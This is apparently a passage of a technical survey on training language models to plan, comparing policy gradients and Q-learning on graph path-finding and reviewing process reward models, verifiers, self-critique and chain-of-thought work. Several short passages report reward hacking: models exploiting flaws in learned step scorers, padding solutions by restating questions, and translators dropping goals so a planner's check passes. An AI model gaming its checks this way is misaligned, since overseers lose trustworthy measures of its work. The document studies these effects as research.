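The model has to find a path through a network of 100 nodes joined by one-way edges. Each possible edge exists with a probability of 0.15, and no path leads back to its start. The prompt names a source and a target, and the model writes the nodes of a path from one to the other. The answer is correct if every step follows an edge and the last node is the target. The model first trains on recorded paths for about 20% of the source-target pairs that a path connects, and is then tested on other pairs.

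Unlike in the star-graph test, the graph never changes and the prompt does not list its edges, so the model has to store them in its weights.

The main model is a transformer with a single layer. When it chooses the next node, it attends mostly to the target, and it also has direct access to the current node. The theory therefore assumes that its scores depend on these two nodes alone. In a simplified version, the score for moving from node $j$ to node $k$ on the way to target $t$ is the sum of two table entries:

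$$f(t,j)[k]=W^M[j,k]+W^V[t,k]$$

The first table can record which edges exist, and the second can record which nodes lead to which targets. With both tables complete, the model can find a path by repeatedly choosing a neighbor that leads to the target. The second table stores the look-ahead, so the model does not need to trace the rest of the route.

### What supervised training leaves out

An earlier paper from the same group, *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), proved that a one-layer transformer can hold both tables, but found that next-token training completes only the first. The model did not learn that node $k$ leads to target $t$ unless a training path to $t$ had passed through $k$ after its first node.

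Suppose the training data contain the paths 1→2→3 and 3→4→5. Joining them gives a path from 1 to 5. But no training path to 5 passes through 2, so the model has no record that 2 is a good step toward 5. In tests on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, accuracy was much lower for most pairs that required joining segments in this way. Even models with six layers had this difficulty. *ALPINE* traces it to the training loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data and rises when the model gives probability to a connection absent from them.

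*Benefits and Pitfalls* states the ideal result of supervised training exactly. If $N_{t,j,k}$ counts the training paths to $t$ that go from $j$ to $k$, the model's probability for $k$ becomes

$$P(k\mid t,j)=\frac{N_{t,j,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{t,j,k'}}$$

If eight of ten training paths with the same target and current node continue to one node and two continue to another, the model assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%, even when both are equally good. When a target and current node never occur together in the data, the loss does not depend on which next node the model predicts for them. The model may then choose a node because it often appeared alongside the target. Further training on the same paths steadily lowered test accuracy.

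Studies of other planning problems suggest similar gaps. *CARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat supervised training on planning benchmarks for language models. One explanation it offers is that the benchmarks give only one solution to problems that have several, which encourages memorization. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyzes supervised training on perfect shortest paths, which never show how to back out of a wrong turn.

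### How policy gradients improve and then lose variety

The policy-gradient learner in *Benefits and Pitfalls* receives a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 0 cancels the update, so wrong paths have no direct effect. The loss is then exactly the next-token loss on the correct paths the model generated. The method is therefore supervised training on a dataset that the model keeps renewing. Its advantage comes from exploration, because a newly sampled path can contain a useful step that the original data lacked. Test accuracy rose under policy gradients but fell with continued supervised training.

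This exact equivalence holds only without a baseline. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so it also pushes down the probability of wrong answers.

Exploration shrinks as training continues. Suppose two next nodes are both correct and each has a 50% probability. With a step size of 0.5, sampling one node once raises its probability to 62%, so it is more likely to be sampled again. The expected change in the model's raw scores is zero, but random drift moves the probabilities away from an even split. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the distance from an even split never decreases, even after the model reaches perfect accuracy.

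They measured variety by sampling 100 paths for each pair of nodes and counting the different correct ones. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the model eventually wrote only one path per pair. Test accuracy fell as variety disappeared.

The proof does not carry over directly to GRPO, because subtracting the average leaves no update when every answer is correct. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe another cause, which operates before that point. Under idealized training, the probabilities of two answers, $p_i$ and $p_j$, change as follows:

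$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j$$

Here $t$ is training time and $A$ is an answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and all other answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so $A$ is 0.6 for both correct answers. But their terms in the equation are 0.18 and 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that any mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, and that the concentration on one answer comes from how training changes the probabilities. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduced the effect in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where GRPO eventually concentrated on the one the model was most likely to produce at the start.

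#### Ways to preserve variety

With a KL penalty, the trained probability $q(k)$ of any step that the model in *Benefits and Pitfalls* still uses settles at

$$q(k)\propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{base}}$ is the starting probability, $p(k)$ is the chance that the step belongs to a correct path, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Two equally good steps keep their original proportions, which preserves variety if the starting model had any.

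The penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. Suppose that model gives the only correct step a probability of 10% and a wrong step 90%. With $\lambda=0.5$, training raises the correct step's probability to only 45%, while with $\lambda=0.1$ it reaches 99.96%. In the experiments, stronger penalties likewise preserved more paths but limited training accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward, dividing it by how often the same answer appears in the current group of samples. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version covered all four. A fairly small change can therefore let policy gradients preserve variety, so their loss of variety is not a decisive argument for Q-learning.

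### Q-learning with a reward for each step

For Q-learning, Wang and colleagues treat the model's raw scores as Q-values. A step gains a reward of 1 if it reaches the target and loses 1 if it uses an edge that does not exist. All other steps get 0. Training moves each score toward the step's reward plus the highest score at the next node. The next node's score is not discounted, and it is left out when the step reaches the target.

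The scores converge to

$$f(t,j)[k]=A(j,k)+R(t,k)-1$$

where $A(j,k)$ is 1 if there is an edge from $j$ to $k$ and 0 otherwise. Similarly, $R(t,k)$ is 1 if $k$ is the target or can reach it, and 0 otherwise.

Take a graph with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→5 and 3→4. If the current node is 1 and the target is 5, the final scores are as follows:

| Next node | Edge from node 1 | Leads to node 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
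| 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | −1 |
| 5 | No | Is the target | 0 |

The step from 2 to 5 earns a reward of 1, and the step from 1 to 2 then takes on the same value. Jumping from 1 to 5 gains 1 for arriving and loses 1 for the missing edge, so it scores 0. Moving from 1 to 3 is legal, but every route from 3 to 5 has to use a missing edge, so that move also scores 0.

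Passing values backward in this way can supply the connections that *ALPINE* found missing. In the earlier example with the paths 1→2→3 and 3→4→5, the value of reaching 5 passes from 4 back to 3, then to 2. The two paths can be stitched together, as in a maze, because they meet at the same state, node 3 with target 5.

In the main experiment, Q-learning with step rewards roughly matched the training accuracy of policy gradients and did much better on the test pairs. It also performed about as well when another policy chose the training steps, as expected of an off-policy method.

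All valid next nodes eventually receive a score of 1, so Q-learning does not have to prefer one correct path over another. If the model samples the next node by converting the scores in the table into probabilities in the usual way, node 2 gets only 45%, because the gaps between the scores are small. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 before converting them raises this to 99.99%. If the valid steps have equal scores, a low temperature makes mistakes rare without favoring one valid step over another, but it also magnifies any small errors that remain in the scores.

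### Why the final reward was not enough

When the Q-learner received a reward only for completing a valid path, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on both the training and test pairs. With the same kind of reward, policy gradients reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs.

The failure occurs because the learner scores steps using a state that contains only the target and the current node, while the reward for the last step depends on whether all the earlier steps were legal. An illegal jump to node 2 leads to the same state as a legal step there.

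In the small graph, if 60% of the paths ending with the step from 2 to 5 were valid up to that point, that last step is worth 0.6 on average. The step from 1 to 2 inherits this value, and so does the illegal step from 4 to 2. The step from 1 to 4 then also becomes worth 0.6, because node 4 now appears to have a good continuation. Eventually every step to a node other than the target has the same value, whether or not the edge exists, so the values no longer distinguish good steps from bad ones. As the model takes more illegal steps, this shared value may fall.

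Despite this result, Q-learning can sometimes succeed without step rewards. In ordinary text generation, the state is all the text so far, including any illegal step. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested Q-learning on a small problem with this kind of state. The learner chose a sequence of letters and received a final reward of 1 for any of four correct sequences and 0 for all others. It succeeded with this final reward alone.

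But it settled on one sequence, ACD, even though the other three were just as good and should in principle have scored equally. Wang and colleagues guarantee equal scores by assuming that training keeps exploring every possible step, which is much easier with 100 nodes than with all possible texts. Using the full text as the state also removes the meeting points where Q-learning can join separate paths. The compressed state in *Benefits and Pitfalls* thus makes joining paths easy but causes the failure with a final reward.

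### How fair and how general the comparison is

The appendix of *Benefits and Pitfalls* confirms that policy gradients never received the edge-by-edge signal. In both the proofs and the additional experiments, their reward is a single number for the complete path. Q-learning's better test accuracy could therefore come from the learning method, the extra information, or both. A fairer experiment would give policy gradients a penalty for each missing edge too.

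Other theoretical work suggests that this difference matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that policy gradients can learn to combine several steps from a final reward, but only up to a critical length. Beyond that length, the training signal becomes almost flat. Supervising the individual steps overcomes this limit.

Q-learning did less well in an appendix experiment whose reinforcement learning stage included node pairs absent from supervised training. It converged more slowly than it had in the main experiment, and more slowly than policy gradients, possibly because the starting model failed so often on the new pairs. Policy gradients with little or no KL penalty learned these pairs well, but without the penalty they gradually forgot older ones. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance between learning new pairs and retaining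 old ones.

#### Scores that give no direction

The final scores also don't reflect route length. A neighbor one step from the target and a neighbor ten steps away both receive a score of 1. This does little harm in the random graph, because it has no loops and a path of valid steps must eventually reach the target.

This is a serious problem in Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks. Wang and colleagues represented the four-block version as a graph of 73 arrangements connected by legal moves. Every move is reversible and every arrangement can be reached from every other, so $R(t,k)$ is always 1. At convergence, every legal move has a score of 1, so the scores show which moves are legal but not which ones lead toward the goal. Before convergence, nearby arrangements may score higher because the reward reaches them first, but under the formula this difference disappears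 at convergence.

A discount factor below 1 would help. With $\gamma=0.9$, moving to an arrangement one step from the goal would be worth 0.9, and moving to an arrangement two steps away would be worth 0.81.

The Blocksworld experiment measured how well the model's weights represented the legal moves. The model had first had supervised training on 50,000 paths covering all pairs of arrangements. Both methods improved this measure, and Q-learning recovered the moves almost completely. This is good evidence that the model learned the legal moves but weak evidence that it could plan, because the experiment did not test whether the resulting plans reached their goals.

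#### New graphs

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) studies a task in which every prompt describes two new chains of nodes in scrambled order, so memorizing a graph doesn't help. The model has to name the last node of the chain that contains a given starting node. It may write other nodes first, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

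Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradients can teach a one-layer transformer to follow the correct chain node by node, provided the training data includes enough easy examples that start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model's behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training. Yang and colleagues describe R³, a practical method based on a similar idea, which starts training near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point backward.

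This is more general than memorizing a map, and it uses neither Q-values nor step rewards. However, the chains never branch, so the model learns to follow a route rather than choose between routes. The model must write out the intermediate nodes because, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve chains of every length in a single step.

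Look-ahead matters more on branching graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyzes a searcher that explores a graph, backtracks from dead ends, and considers routes up to a fixed number of steps ahead. On a graph of 100 nodes, its bound implies that a searcher looking two steps ahead may need 65 moves for every move on the shortest path. Looking 17 steps ahead reduces this to ten. The paper links longer look-ahead to deeper networks, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from a single layer.

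### Tests with larger language models

No one appears to have directly replicated the comparison in a large language model, but later experiments test parts of it. ROVER, developed by He and colleagues, uses only final rewards to learn a different kind of Q-value. It estimates the probability that a model would reach a correct answer if it chose every later token at random. In principle this is enough to find a solution, because the probability is above 0 only if a correct continuation exists.

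The exact probabilities would be far too small to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one correct ending of ten tokens, the value would be $10^{-50}$. The practical version derives its Q-values from changes in the model's token probabilities, and credits every token with the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average.

He et al. trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and compared ROVER with several policy-gradient methods. Over seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with ROVER and 41.1% with the best alternative. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 1.2 points. ROVER also produced more varied solutions, finding 17 different correct equations in one Countdown puzzle, compared with three for GRPO. These results support learning values to preserve variety, and they show that step rewards are not always necessary. They are not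 evidence for taking the maximum over next actions, as Q-learning does, because ROVER averages over the next tokens.

Q-learning is also no longer clearly better at learning from another policy's attempts. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a policy-optimization method based on optimal advantages to train language models on answers from an older version of the model. Training remained effective even when that version was more than 400 updates behind.

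## Checking reasoning step by step

On the path-finding problems, Q-learning worked when each step had its own reward, which a program could supply by looking up which edges existed. A line of algebra can't be checked with such a lookup, so since 2021 researchers have trained networks to score written reasoning. They use the scores to choose among finished answers, to reward individual steps during training, and to guide searches like those described earlier. How much this helps with planning depends on what the scores measure.

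### Verifiers for finished solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and a method for solving more of them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as a generator and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution had reached the right answer. For a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6-billion-parameter models in both roles, this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once.

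The verifier made a prediction after every token and was trained to match the outcome of the whole solution. This taught it a Monte Carlo value, the chance that the generator would finish correctly from that point. A verifier that scored only the complete text learned faster at first but ended up less accurate, although dropout, a standard safeguard against memorization, largely closed the gap. At run time, the system used these values only to rank finished solutions, not to choose the next step.

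Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse clues, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, then fell. The more solutions the generator writes, the more likely the verifier is to give a wrong one a high score. Q-learning has the same problem when it takes a maximum over noisy estimates.

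### Human labels for each step

The labels used to train a verifier on outcomes don't show where a failed solution went wrong, and they mark a solution as correct if its answer is right, even when the reasoning is bad. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to locate the errors. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems. Each label marks a step as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained their verifier only on the labels up to the first bad step.

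To get more from this expensive work, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model (PRM). Each had to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

The PRM is a language model that reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts a single token that stands for the step's label, so it can be trained with ordinary next-token prediction. The score for the whole solution can be either the product of the probabilities that the individual steps are correct or the lowest of those probabilities. The two methods can disagree because the product penalizes length. For example, a solution with twenty steps at 0.98 has a product of 0.67, about the same as a solution with four steps at 0.99 and one doubtful step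 at 0.70, but their lowest scores are 0.98 and 0.70.

For the main test, a generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem in a subset of MATH. A second test used 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams.

| How the answer was selected | MATH | Recent exams |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

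The PRM's lead on MATH grew with the number of candidates. The comparison was not quite fair, because the outcome model had trained on different solutions and about ten times as many of them. Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers and every model trained on the same solutions. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, even when the outcome labels counted right answers with faulty reasoning as wrong, so knowing where the error lies is useful in itself.

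In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found similar error rates with both kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to their own much larger number of step labels. Their result is strong evidence that step labels produce better critics, but it doesn't show whether the generator planned any better, because the generator never learned from the PRM.

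### Correct steps and promising steps

A PRM trained on human labels estimates whether a step is correct, while a value function estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from that step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that researchers have often trained a model to estimate the likelihood of success and then used it as though it measured correctness.

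Suppose that $x+y=10$ and $xy=21$, and the question asks for $x^2+y^2$, which is 58. The success rates below are invented, but they show how the two quantities can come apart:

| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2+y^2=(x+y)^2-2xy$ | Yes | 95% |
| $x^2+y^2=(x-y)^2+2xy$ | Yes | 10% |
| $x^2+y^2=(x+y)^2+2xy=142$ | No | 40% |

The second step is true, but a weak model may get stuck because it doesn't have the value of $x-y$. The third step has the wrong sign. A model that checks its work might find that 7 and 3 satisfy both conditions, that their squares add up to 58, and that it should have subtracted.

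A step's value, unlike its correctness, depends partly on which model continues from it. A stronger model could still solve the problem from the second step by calculating that $(x-y)^2$ is $100-84=16$, so the step's value would be close to 1 for that model. In planning, however, a correct step can have no value for any model. The corrected third table in the wedding example followed every rule but made the seating impossible to complete.

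The distinction also determines how to combine step scores. If a solution's chances of success after each step are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the final score shows that it succeeded, while the product, about 0.3, makes it look poor. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the final score worked best for models trained on chances of success, and that the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on judgments of correctness.

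### Labels from repeated completion

Paying people to label steps is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a language model called the completer. It starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times, and a program checks the answers. The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. For a three-step solution with eight completions from each step, the count might look like this:

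| Completions start after | Correct answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label is a Monte Carlo value. The hard label is the best outcome in the sample, so it is roughly similar to the maximum in Q-learning. Neither measures correctness directly, although *Math-Shepherd* calls the trained model a process reward model.

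Both labels are noisy measures of correctness. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, the hard label will mark that step correct 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. But if a correct step on a difficult problem also leads to success only 10% of the time, the hard label will mark it incorrect 43% of the time with eight completions. When Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels from four completions matched 86% of theirs, and agreement declined with more completions.

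The labels were still useful. Choosing among 256 candidate solutions from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, *Math-Shepherd* selected a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems in a MATH sample, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for voting. The differences were much smaller with a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model: 47.0% for *Math-Shepherd*, 45.3% for the outcome model and 45.4% for voting.

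Wang, Li and colleagues also used the scores as rewards at the end of each step in PPO training. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%. The checker no longer helped with the improved model's solutions. Ranking them with *Math-Shepherd* gave 41.1% on the MATH sample, slightly worse than the 42.3% from voting.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared sources of labels by training otherwise similar 7-billion-parameter PRMs and giving them two tests. In one, the PRM picked the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first error in a solution or recognize that there was none.

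| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of eight | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses from one test to the other, partly because the generator often reached right answers through wrong steps, especially on harder problems. A strict checker marks these solutions down, which lowers its score on the best-of-eight test. Voting, which doesn't check steps, scored 66.2 and beat all three PRMs, so selecting good answers doesn't prove that a model checks reasoning well.

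Repeated completion and the judging model agreed on the location of the error for about 40% of the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained only on these solutions scored 67.6 and 73.5 on the two tests.

Repeated completion also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 further pieces of reasoning. *SCAN* (2025) treats this computation and the noise in the labels as the method's two main problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its verifier writes out its reasoning about a solution and is rewarded only for predicting the outcome correctly. This training also improved the verifier's ability to check steps, presumably because finding errors helps it predict the outcome.

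### Rewards for progress

Even an accurate value, meaning an estimate of the chance of success, can make a bad reward. Suppose a strong model could solve a problem 90% of the time from almost any starting point. If the reward for each step were the chance of success after it, restating the question would earn 0.9, and ten restatements would earn 9. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that models they trained on values from strong solvers learned only to rephrase the question.

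Their remedy is to reward the change in the chance of success:

$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, the model whose chance of success the reward measures. Restating the question now gets no reward, because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success. Over a complete solution, the changes add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success, so padding cannot increase the total.

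Progress also matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. For example, a step in one partial solution might lower its chance of success from 0.55 to 0.50, while a step in another raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. Ranking by value alone keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm. Adding the change to the value gives scores of 0.45 and 0.60, so the search keeps the second, which is improving.

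The prover should differ from the model in training. Policy gradients already credit each step with its effect on the model's own chances, so a reward for the same quantity adds no information. Nor should the prover be too strong. Suppose that the model succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, and the prover is the same model with several attempts and a perfect way to pick the best:

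| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover distinguishes the two steps most clearly with four attempts, while with 32 it succeeds after either one. The experiments followed this pattern. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with a weaker 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

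On MATH, a search that combined value and progress was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model. Using progress as a training reward gave a gain of more than 7% over outcome rewards and made learning about six times as efficient. With search, the trained model also solved problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. This is some of the best evidence that step values can help a model find new solutions rather than pick out ones it already produces. The values store look-ahead, and the search also compares partial solutions at run time.

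### Missing steps and exploited scores

A checker can only select from the solutions that the generator produces. In the best-of-eight test of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 74.7% of problems, so even a perfect selector would have failed on the other quarter. Their strongest process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, selected a correct solution for 69.3% of problems. An outcome reward model of the same size did so for 68.9%, which suggests that step scores added little to selection at that scale. Training with step rewards can make a rare good step more common, but only if the model produces that step at least once.

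Some PRMs may barely judge the steps. For four publicly released models, the final step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared outcome models and PRMs across 14 domains. Its results contradict the usual assumption, based mainly on work in mathematics, that PRMs are better. Researchers have since built step checkers for medicine, science and laboratory protocols. The one for laboratory protocols, described in *BioPRM* (2026), predicts the type of each error as well as its location.

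A learned checker is more likely to be exploited when it supplies the training reward, because training then reinforces whatever the checker overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. This risk also contributed to DeepSeek's decision to drop PRMs from R1. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead has a program check each operation against its declared input and output types. This check is harder to exploit than a network's prediction, but it shows only that a step has the right form, not that it helps solve the problem.

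### Checking plans

In formal planning problems, a program can check a plan's validity as well as its form. The formal description of the task specifies what each action requires and changes, so the program can follow the plan from the starting state and report the first illegal move or unmet goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics test it. If a critic rejects the plan, the problems it found are added to the next prompt and the model tries again. The critics for hard constraints are sound, meaning that they never accept an invalid plan, so any plan that passes all the critics is valid as long as the formal description is accurate.

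This guarantee doesn't cover finding a plan. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being valid, 15 attempts would produce at least one valid plan 79% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, that would fall to 1.5%. Good feedback can improve these odds, but the language model must still produce the missing step.

Kambhampati's group insists on external critics because it found that models judge their own plans poorly. In its 2023 experiments on Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, using the same language model to write and check plans improved results only modestly, because the checker accepted nearly all of the wrong plans. Such errors make a checker much less useful. For example, if half of all plans are valid and the checker accepts 95% of the valid ones and 80% of the invalid ones, only 54% of accepted plans are valid. If it accepted only 10% of the invalid ones, 90% of accepted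 plans would be valid. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024) extends the criticism from planning to other reasoning tasks.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) reported much better results without an external checker. The critique prompt lists every action's preconditions and effects and tells the model to go through the plan one action at a time, writing down the state each action produces. If the model finds a fault, the plan and the critique go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds. An external validator measured the final accuracy but gave the model no feedback.

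| Model and task | Without critique | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3–5 blocks | 68% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, hard package deliveries | 18.9% | 32.8% |

The smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly on deliveries but not on Blocksworld. The negative 2023 findings therefore seem to reflect particular models and prompts rather than a fixed limit of language models. The gains may also depend on having exact rules to check against. Bohnet and colleagues note that earlier attempts at self-correction on general reasoning questions sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

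When the model took a majority vote over five critiques on Blocksworld, it did almost as well as a version of the loop with a perfect checker, so most of its remaining failures probably came from an inability to write a correct plan rather than from undetected errors. The written critique is a form of look-ahead at run time, since the model works out the consequences of each action before settling on a plan. The critique involved no reinforcement learning or learned values.

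A model can exploit even a sound checker if it writes the problem being checked. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate tasks from ordinary language into a formal planning language. A classical planner then searched for a solution. If a task asks for block A on B and B on C, the model can make it easier by leaving out the second goal, and the planner will then find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

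Their model plays three roles: an Actor that writes the translation, a Judge that predicts whether the planner will succeed, and an Editor that uses error messages to repair failed translations. PPO rewards the Actor for the planner's success and a high score from the Judge, and the Editor for success with few repairs. Average success across four planning domains was 70.8%, compared with 35.5% for an earlier translation method that used GPT-4o without this training. Success was 66.3% when counting only translations that preserved the original task. The Judge cannot fully prevent translations that change the task, because it too is trained on whether the planner succeeds. The classical planner does all the searching, so the gain comes from better descriptions of the problems, not from better planning by the language model.

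## Inner monologue and written reasoning

A checker can send its objections to a language model as text before anyone carries out the plan, and a robot can similarly send back the results of its actions. In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google connected a language model to robots that had a set of short skills, such as picking up a named object. After each skill, other components reported in plain text whether it had succeeded and which objects were in view. The system added these reports to the prompt, and the language model chose the next skill. The researchers gave the model a few examples in its prompt instead of training it for this.

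### Replanning after a failure

In one episode, the instruction was to put any two blocks in the purple bowl. The model chose the purple block, which the researchers had deliberately made too heavy for the robot. The attempt failed, and the line "the purple block is too heavy" was added to the prompt. The model then proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task. None of the examples in the prompt showed a similar change of plan.

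On a real tabletop, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks or sort fruit from bottles while the researchers added random errors to its movements. Over ten runs of each task, it succeeded 20% of the time without feedback, 40% with only reports of success or failure, 45% with only reports about objects, and 90% with both. The version without feedback was at a serious disadvantage because it received a list of visible objects only once, at the start, and one of the three blocks was hidden from the camera, so part of the gain came from learning that the block existed.

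Tests in an office kitchen compared a version with feedback to SayCan, an earlier system that multiplies the language model's probability for each skill by an estimate of whether the robot can currently carry it out. Q-networks produced those estimates, but each estimate covered only a single skill, such as picking up a can. The order of the skills came from the language model. Over 120 trials, feedback raised success from 30.8% to 60.4%. Much of the difference came from trials in which people deliberately made skills fail. In those trials, SayCan succeeded at most 12.5% of the time on any type of task, while the version with feedback succeeded 33% to 75% of the time. A person supplied the object reports in the kitchen tests.

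These gains mostly measure replanning (choosing again after a step fails) rather than planning before acting. The model could not have known in advance that the purple block was too heavy, so trying it was reasonable. In the wedding example, by contrast, the guest list contained all the information needed to avoid the dead end.

One simulated version came closer to planning. The model first wrote the goal as a list of conditions, and after each move it wrote which conditions remained unmet. Compared with a version that was told only which objects were present, this raised success at stacking all the blocks from 4% to 26%, and at putting blocks in matching bowls from 56% to 82%. The list helps the model keep track of the goal, but writing it doesn't involve comparing different ways to reach that goal.

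### Reasoning without outside feedback

The robot's prompt combined the model's own text with reports from outside, but in chain-of-thought prompting the model writes all the intermediate text itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought six more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only questions and answers. When they also included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

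Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models often did worse than when they answered directly. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, an early sign that a model's reasoning can read well and still be wrong.

#### STaR

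Prompting can bring out only the reasoning a model is already able to produce. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned it into a training method:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The method keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For the other questions, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
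4. The original model trains on all the successful reasoning, without the hints, and the cycle starts again.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from questions it cannot yet solve. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR scored 72.5%. When trained on answers alone, the same model scored 60.0% and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for training without written steps.

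Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It has no value function, so all the steps in a successful trace get equal credit, including any that were mistaken or unnecessary.

#### Quiet-STaR

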